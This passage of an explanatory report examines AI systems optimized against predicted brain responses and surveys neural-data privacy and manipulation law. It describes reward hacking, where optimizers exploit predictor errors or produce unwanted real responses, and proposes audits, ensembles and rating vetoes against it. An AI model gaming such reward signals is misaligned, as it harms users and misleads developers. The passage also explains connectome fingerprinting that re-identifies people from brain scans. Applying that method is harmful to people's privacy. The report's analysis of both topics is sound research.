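A system trained to raise a predicted brain response can fail in two ways. It may exploit errors in the predictor, raising the score without producing the response in real brains. It may also produce the real response using content that the people responding would reject. The music generator's score rose without a detectable effect on listeners, which is consistent with the first failure. The awkward drive sentences did change readers' brain responses, but few people would want an assistant to write that way.

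Better encoding models make fewer wrong predictions, but they can also make harmful stimuli more effective. If a chatbot's reward model wrongly predicts that a phrase causes craving, the phrase does little harm. When the prediction is correct, the phrase makes quitting harder for a smoker who is trying to stop, and the developer may also be liable under laws on manipulation.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) recounts an early debate about AI and happiness that involved both problems. Hibbard proposed in a 2002 book that future superintelligent systems should maximize human happiness. Yudkowsky asked how such a system would measure happiness. If it counted smiling faces, the most efficient solution would be to fill the universe with tiny molecular smileys. Hibbard and others replied that a system that confused smileys with happiness would hardly be intelligent, let alone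 superintelligent.

The reply is reasonable about what an intelligent system would understand, but that understanding does not determine what training rewards. A student can know that memorizing old exam papers is not learning physics and still do it for the grade. Heylighen doubts the more extreme scenarios and thinks language models absorb many human values from text, but he accepts that AI systems exploit badly specified rewards.

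Measuring happiness in the brain would deal with Yudkowsky's smiley example, since a smiley has no brain to scan. Using predicted brain responses would not solve the problem, because an encoding model gives a prediction for any picture, including a smiley. The face-like patterns that Bladon and Bent generated are close to an equivalent of Yudkowsky's smileys for TRIBE v2. Even perfect measurement would not rule out a system that keeps everyone on heroin drips, which is Byrnes's example of the second problem.

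### Remedies

The most direct way to check a predictor's accuracy on optimized content is to scan new people as they view it. Testing only on ordinary material can miss a failure, as the monkey experiment showed. Even a small test showed that the music generator's score was unreliable. But scanning is slow, and a developer who keeps revising the system until it passes is also optimizing for the test. New scans also cannot show whether people approve of their own responses. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends judging the final system with held-out human judgments, adversarial prompts and safety tests.

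Limiting the search keeps the content closer to material the predictor was trained on. Chen and colleagues stopped at the earliest image that reached 95% of the largest predicted change, partly because later images began to look alike. A stricter limit is to search only existing material. In the amygdala experiment, the best photographs worked as well as the generated images.

The right limit is hard to know in advance. In *Better Call Reward*, accuracy had fallen to 33% when the divergence from the original model was only about 0.007, so a typical drift penalty would have been very small. A limit also fails if the predictor's worst error is on common outputs. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a numerical example in which the score is far too high for an output that is already common. Even a search that could adjust only one setting reduced the true reward from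 0.31 to about 0.04.

A developer can set the limit by collecting true judgments for a small audit set. *Whether or Where?* (2026) proposes estimating how true quality changes with a candidate's rank on the score, then using that estimate to decide when to restrict selection. In the three-output example, an audit with enough top-scoring outputs would reveal the trick, and the developer could then choose from four candidates instead of 100. The audit has to oversample the highest scores because a random sample of 50 outputs would contain only one trick on average.

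Another option is to average several predictors, so that content has to exploit errors in most of them at once. *Whether or Where?* notes that ensembles of reward models can reduce some kinds of over-optimization. The benefit depends on how different the models' errors are. Averaging eight models reduces the error variance to 12.5% of a single model's if their errors are independent, but only to 56% if half of the variance is common to all eight.

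NeuroVolve's eight encoding models were fitted to different people's brain responses but used the same pretrained image network, so they probably share some errors. Chen and colleagues added a second set of models built on a different network, which is a better safeguard. However, they fitted both sets to scans of the same eight people and used the second set to pick the final images, so its predictions for those images were not an independent test. Using several models also doesn't protect against content that actually changes the brain in a way people dislike.

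Ratings can address that problem if they act as a veto, so that content people rate below some threshold is rejected whatever its brain score. In Donoso's objective, a high enough brain score can outweigh a poor rating. If raters independently caught 90% of the tricks in the three-output example and never rejected anything else, the expected quality of the best of 100 would rise from 0.47 to 0.81. People would have to rate at least the winning candidates themselves, because a reward model that predicts their ratings is another score that a search can exploit. A veto also has the same weaknesses as ratings, so flattery that pleases raters would still get through.

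The safest choice is to use predicted brain responses only for evaluation and never train on them. This works only if the developer also doesn't use the scores to choose between versions. Releasing the highest-scoring of 100 versions (best-of-100 search) optimizes for the score, and so does re-editing a video until it scores well on a marketing tool. A developer could instead choose a version using ratings, then calculate its brain score once. If the predicted amygdala response had jumped since the last version, for example, people could read the outputs and find out why.

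## Privacy and manipulation law for measured and predicted brain responses

Recording a person's brain response produces data about that person, and privacy law may give them some control over it. Predicting a response from a video alone produces no data about the people who watch the video, so privacy law may not protect them, even when a company uses the prediction to influence them. Laws against manipulation can apply whether the response was measured or predicted, but they usually require harm.

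### What a recording reveals

Removing the name from a brain scan does not make it anonymous. Finn, Shen and colleagues (2015), in *Functional connectome fingerprinting*, identified people by how activity in different regions of their brains rises and falls together during an fMRI scan. The method has three steps:

1. Divide the brain into regions and correlate the activity of every pair of regions over the scan. With 360 regions, there are 360 × 359 / 2, or 64,620, correlations.
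2. Store the list of correlations as that person's profile.
3. Compute a profile from a new, unnamed scan and find the stored profile it most resembles.

*Spine-prints*, a 2026 paper that extends identifying people by their brain scans to the spinal cord, reports that brain scans picked out the right person up to 95% of the time among 126 people resting in the scanner. Guessing would be right 0.8% of the time. Scientific American's *"Brainprints" Pick Out an Individual from the Crowd* gives a best figure of 99%. The scans came from the Human Connectome Project, which also supplied some of the data for testing TRIBE v2.

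Deleting the most distinctive parts of a profile would offer little protection. In *High-accuracy individual identification using a "thin slice" of the functional connectome*, Byrge and Kennedy (2019) identified individuals from as few as 40 of the 64,620 correlations in a profile. No particular correlations were necessary, and even small random samples worked.

However, this method can identify the person in a scan only if someone already has a named scan of the same person. Few people have one outside a hospital or laboratory. Accuracy also depends on the length of the scans and the time between them, and a larger database contains more people who might be mistaken for one another. A company that sells EEG headsets with user accounts would hold many named recordings, but the fMRI results don't show how well EEG recordings would identify people.

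Recordings can also reveal things unrelated to the purpose they were collected for. Finn and colleagues' profiles predicted fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. The craving signature can help show whether someone uses drugs. Global Issues' *Could your brain data be used against you?* (2026) describes a report in which the UN Secretary-General warns that recordings from gaming or wellness headsets could one day become evidence in court.

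A model adapted to one person creates a further risk. d'Ascoli and colleagues adapted TRIBE v2 to new people using at most an hour of scans from each. A person's scans contain her responses only to what she watched or heard in the scanner, but the adapted model can predict her response to anything, such as a political advertisement or a loan offer, years later and without her knowledge. A company that deletes her scans but keeps the model can still make these predictions. They may be inaccurate, but the company could still act on them.

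### Consent from volunteers and annotators

TRIBE v2 was trained on scans of 25 people from four public data sets. Research volunteers normally sign a consent form that describes the study and how researchers may share the data. The form may allow future research in general terms, but a person who agreed to listen to podcasts for a neuroscience study probably did not consider that her responses might help train a commercial chatbot.

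OpenNeuro, an online archive that hosts several of the data sets used to train or test TRIBE v2, releases data under a CC0 dedication, which waives copyright and allows commercial use. This waiver is separate from the volunteers' consent, so a developer who wants to use the scans for a reward model should check the original consent forms and, if they don't cover that use, ask the volunteers for new consent. This may be feasible with only 25 people.

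Withdrawing is harder because deleting a volunteer's scans from an archive doesn't remove their influence from the released weights, which other people have already downloaded. Only retraining without her scans would reliably do that.

The volunteers' scans also help a company predict how millions of strangers will respond to a video. Those strangers haven't agreed to this, and the volunteers can't consent for them.

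Annotators, the people paid to rate AI outputs, are in a better position because a developer has to collect new recordings from them and can ask for specific permission. The Montana Legislature's *SB 163* (2025) is a useful template, although it applies to few companies. It requires separate express consent for passing data to a named third party and for using it beyond the primary purpose, and express consent for marketing and for sale. A developer could ask annotators for separate consent to record their responses, train a shared model, adapt a model to each annotator, and sell the data.

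An annotator who will lose her job if she refuses the headset is not choosing freely, so the developer should offer equally paid work without it. Annotators also can't choose which parts of their brain activity the electrodes pick up. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 24-1058* (2024) notes this in its findings and adds that users are unlikely to understand how much others can decode from their data, now or in the future. A consent form that limits what the developer may do with a recording therefore protects annotators better than one that only describes the recording.

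### How the laws define neural data

At least six US states have passed laws on neural data. According to Pluribus News, Colorado and California passed theirs in 2024, Montana and Connecticut in 2025, and Vermont in 2026. Delaware's governor signed a sixth law in September 2026. The definitions in the first four laws differ in ways that matter for predicted responses.

| Law | In force since | What it covers | Information inferred from other data |
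|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado HB 24-1058 | August 2024 | Measurements of the central or peripheral nervous system | Not mentioned in the definition |
| California SB 1223 | January 2025 | Measurements of the central or peripheral nervous system | Excluded |
| Montana SB 163 | October 2025 | Measurements, and other "data associated with neural activity" | Excludes physical effects such as pupil dilation |
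| Connecticut SB 1295 | July 2026 | Measurements of the central nervous system only | Not mentioned in the definition |

The central nervous system is the brain and spinal cord, and the peripheral nervous system is the nerves that connect them to the rest of the body. EEG and fMRI data would count as neural data in both California and Connecticut. Data from a wristband that records nerve signals in the arm would count in California but probably not in Connecticut, because Connecticut's definition is narrower (Spivack and Victory, 2025, *Neural Data State Tracker Chart*).

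California's definition of neural data is the clearest about predictions. *Legislative Update and Possible Authorization for CPPA's Positions on Pending Legislation* (Mahoney, 2024), a memo to the state's privacy agency, quotes the definition. Neural data must be "generated by measuring the activity of a consumer's central or peripheral nervous system" and "not inferred from nonneural information". A video is nonneural information, so a response that TRIBE v2 predicts from a video falls outside the definition, even if the prediction is perfect.

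Colorado's act leaves a different gap. It adds "biological data", which includes neural data, to the state's list of sensitive data, but defines biological data as data used or intended "for identification purposes". A developer who uses EEG only to score a chatbot's answers could argue that the recordings aren't sensitive because it isn't using them to identify anyone. The act's opening declaration counts against this argument, since it lists neural data separately from biological data, without the identification condition.

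Montana's definition is the broadest of the four, because a predicted response might count as "data associated with neural activity". But the law's duties apply only to organizations that sell genetic tests to consumers or handle genetic data. Morrison Foerster (2025), a law firm, notes that the legislature could have added makers of neurotechnology but did not.

Connecticut's amendments to its Data Privacy Act, which took effect on 1 July 2026 (WilmerHale, *Connecticut Amends Its Data Privacy Act to Increase Data Protections*, 2026), require a company to get a consumer's consent before processing her neural data. The Neurorights Foundation's *U.S. State Legislation to Protect Neural Data* (2026) describes California's approach as a set of rights to see, correct and delete the data, limit its use, and opt out of its sale. Unlike in Connecticut, a company in California can therefore start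 using the data without consent unless the person objects.

There is no equivalent federal law. The U.S. Congress' *MIND Act of 2025* (2025) would require the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to study neural data for a year and recommend rules, but would not itself give consumers new rights. PolicySoup's *MIND Act of 2025* lists the bill as still in committee. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

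Even so, the bill comes closer than the other texts to addressing predicted responses. Its definition of neural data requires measurement, but its definition of neurotechnology includes systems that predict the activity of a person's nervous system. It also has a category called "other related data" for information, such as eye movements or voice, that could reveal a mental state without any measurement of the nervous system. The bill would require the FTC to recommend standards for computational models of the brain and to consider neuromarketing.

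Another federal bill, the SECURE Data Act, could weaken the state laws. House members introduced this general privacy bill in April 2026 and sent it to committee, according to LegiScan. EPIC, a privacy group, says it would override state privacy laws such as Delaware's.

### An annotator, a user and a viewer

Suppose a company that trains a chatbot measures or predicts the brain responses of three people. The first is a paid annotator who wears an EEG headset while she rates the chatbot's answers. The second is a user who spent an hour in a scanner so that the company could adapt a prediction model to her. The third watches a video that the company edited using a population model, though nobody has ever recorded her brain.

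Suppose that each lives in the state concerned and that the company is large enough for the law to apply. The statutes' wording suggests these answers to whether the neural-data rules protect them:

| | Annotator | User with an adapted model | Viewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Probably not, because she is at work | Her scans, probably; the predictions are doubtful | No |
| California | Yes | Her scans, yes; the predictions, probably not | No |
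| Montana | Only if the company handles genetic data | Only if the company handles genetic data | Probably not |
| Connecticut | Probably not, because she is at work | Her scans, yes; the predictions are doubtful | No |

**The annotator** has the most direct claim to protection, since the company measures her brain, but most of these laws are consumer laws and may not cover her as a worker. Colorado's and Connecticut's privacy acts exclude people acting in an employment context, while California's covers workers. Legislators have started to address this gap. Morrison Foerster's *Emerging Trends as Neural Data Legislation Gains Momentum Across the States* describes bills on employers' collection of neural data, and CalMatters' *Would you trust your boss with data about your brain?* (2026) reports on a California proposal.

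She might be better protected in the European Union. The EU's AI Act of 2024 bans AI systems that infer emotions in the workplace from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons, and its preamble lists satisfaction as an emotion. A company might break this rule if it used a classifier like Zhang and colleagues' to detect its paid annotators' satisfaction from EEG, even if the annotators had consented.

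The user's scans are neural data, but the status of the adapted model is less clear. Its predictions come partly from measurements of her brain, which shaped the weights, and partly from the video, which is nonneural. The company could argue that California's exclusion applies to the predictions, and she could reply that they would differ without her scans. Even if the company is right, the predictions may be ordinary personal information. California's privacy act covers inferences that a business draws to profile someone's preferences or psychological tendencies, so she could still ask to see or delete them.

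**The viewer** has no such claim as long as the company attaches the predicted response only to the video. The score describes the video and would be the same if she had never watched it. But if the company notes in her account that she keeps finishing videos with high predicted craving, and labels her a likely gambler, it holds an inference about her, and general privacy law can apply.

Delaware's new law would be particularly relevant to that label. From January 2027, the state's sensitive data will include neural data and inferences that reveal a sensitive category, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Updating the Delaware Personal Data Privacy Act*. Delaware News, the state government's news service, describes these as inferences "used to reveal or identify" such a category. If the label revealed a health condition, it would be sensitive whether it came from a brain scan, a prediction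 or her viewing history.

Vermont passed two laws on neural data in the same year. From January 2028, one will classify neural data as sensitive and require consent. The other recognizes a right to "mental and neural data privacy", but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Perseverance Pays Off for Vermont Privacy Efforts* notes that this law doesn't define neurotechnology or place any duties on businesses.

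### Chile's ruling and UNESCO's recommendation

In August 2023, Chile's Supreme Court was the first court to rule that a consumer neurotechnology company had violated a person's constitutional rights by failing to protect his brain data. The Transmitter's *Govern neurodata by how it's used, not where it's from* (2026), by José Muñoz, recounts the case. Guido Girardi, a physician and former senator, bought an EEG headset from the San Francisco company Emotiv and chose its free licence, but he could not get his own recordings without paying for a "Pro" licence. Emotiv stored the recordings in its cloud, where they would remain even if he deleted his account, and its privacy policy let it share them for purposes he had not specifically approved. Muñoz is not a neutral observer, since he contributed to a brief supporting Girardi.

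Girardi had accepted the privacy policy, but the court still sided with him. This suggests that a general "I agree" may not cover a developer's later decision to train a reward model on headset recordings. Chile had amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. That wording could cover the annotator and the user in the example, but it may not apply to a population model's prediction, which comes from other people's brain activity.

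In its Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, adopted in November 2025, UNESCO asks governments to protect mental privacy and freedom of thought, require explicit consent, and guard against employers using neurotechnology to monitor or profile workers. The Recommendation also covers some nonneural data that can reveal mental states, which makes it broader than California's law. But it isn't binding, so none of the three people could sue a company for ignoring it.

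### Manipulation without personal data

The AI Act's ban on manipulation, which has applied since February 2025, does not depend on whether a company holds data about the person it influences. It could therefore protect the viewer where privacy law does not. To fall under the ban, an AI system must meet several conditions:

1. It uses subliminal techniques, or techniques that are purposefully manipulative or deceptive.
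2. The aim or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. They make a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

Most content edited to raise a predicted brain response would not meet these conditions. Suppose a marketer moves the most striking shot to the start of a shoe advertisement because a tool gives that version a higher score. Viewers can see the shot and still compare prices, and the worst likely result is that they buy shoes they don't need. The Act's preamble also states that ordinary lawful advertising is not in itself harmful manipulation.

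A harder case is a gambling app whose developer generates thousands of messages, keeps those predicted to cause the most craving, and sends them to people who have tried to stop gambling. The harm could be significant, since some of these people may lose their savings. People would dispute whether the technique is "purposefully manipulative", because every advertiser tries to make people want something. Records showing that the developer selected messages for craving and dropped those that mentioned the risk of losing would be evidence that it intended to impair people's decisions.

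The third condition requires a comparison with what people would otherwise have done. Suppose the developer sends an ordinary message to 1,000 randomly chosen users and the selected message to another 1,000. If 50 people in the first group and 70 in the second deposit money, the selected message caused about 20 extra deposits, assuming it put nobody off. Nobody can tell which 20 of the 70 would otherwise have kept their money. But the ban covers distorting the behaviour of a group as well as of one person, so this evidence might be enough.

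Such evidence is scarce for predicted brain responses. Researchers have shown that designed images and sentences can change brain activity in new people, but they have rarely tested whether the content changes what people decide. A high predicted score therefore wouldn't prove distortion. The Act also doesn't require such a score, because it would treat a message selected by clicks the same way if it had the same effect and caused the same harm.

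The AI Act also bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation, which could apply to messages aimed at people in debt. Like the first ban, this one requires material distortion of behaviour and significant harm, so it would not cover a video feed that wastes twenty minutes of a teenager's time, unless the effects added up to significant harm.

In the United States, the FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices. Antonopoulos notes in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy* that this power can extend to collecting and using neural data, but that the FTC has to apply the tests case by case. The FTC can use this power without a definition of neural data, so predicted responses are not automatically excluded. But to show that a practice is unfair, it must prove a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that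 is not outweighed by the benefits.

### Should brain data have its own laws?

Supporters of special laws argue that brain data is fundamentally different from other data. Colorado's legislature found that each brain is unique, that recordings always contain sensitive information, and that people disclose that information involuntarily. People can't control what an electrode picks up the way they control what they write in a message. A recording may also become more revealing after they share it, as decoding models improve.

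The Neurorights Foundation, which worked on several of the state laws, wants new ones to cover only measured neural data. It describes data inferred from other sensors as much less sensitive and says that the first four states all considered and rejected broader protection. Its political reason is that almost everyone supports protecting neural data, while companies that profit from each kind of sensor data oppose protecting that kind. California's narrow law, SB 1223, still drew opposition from the state's Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

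The legal scholar Daniel Solove argues in *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind* (2026) that protecting neural data is necessary but far from sufficient, because companies can learn so much about mental activity from other data. A law meant to protect the mind would leave most of the problem unsolved if it covered an EEG reading of someone's anxiety but not the same conclusion drawn from her searches.

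The experiments on preference support Solove on this point. In the study of Kickstarter films, participants' ratings predicted their own funding decisions far better than their brain activity did, so behaviour can be more revealing than a scan. But the participants chose to give those ratings, so the argument about involuntary disclosure still distinguishes brain recordings from ratings. It distinguishes brain recordings much less clearly from eye movements or a trembling voice.

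A law about inferences is also harder to apply than one about neural data. An inspector can usually establish whether a company put electrodes on someone's head, but it is much harder to say when a music service that recommends sad songs has inferred that a listener is depressed. Delaware protects both neural data and sensitive inferences, but companies there will still have to work out when they have made such an inference.

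Muñoz would regulate neural data by how people use it rather than where it comes from, partly so that basic researchers can keep sharing scans. Such a rule could let a laboratory publish fMRI data but forbid a casino from targeting people by their craving, whether it measured that craving, predicted it or guessed it from their spending. Targeting requires some information about each person, so the rule would not cover a casino that showed everyone the same advertisement, edited with a population model to raise craving. Only a rule about the advertisement's effects would protect those viewers.
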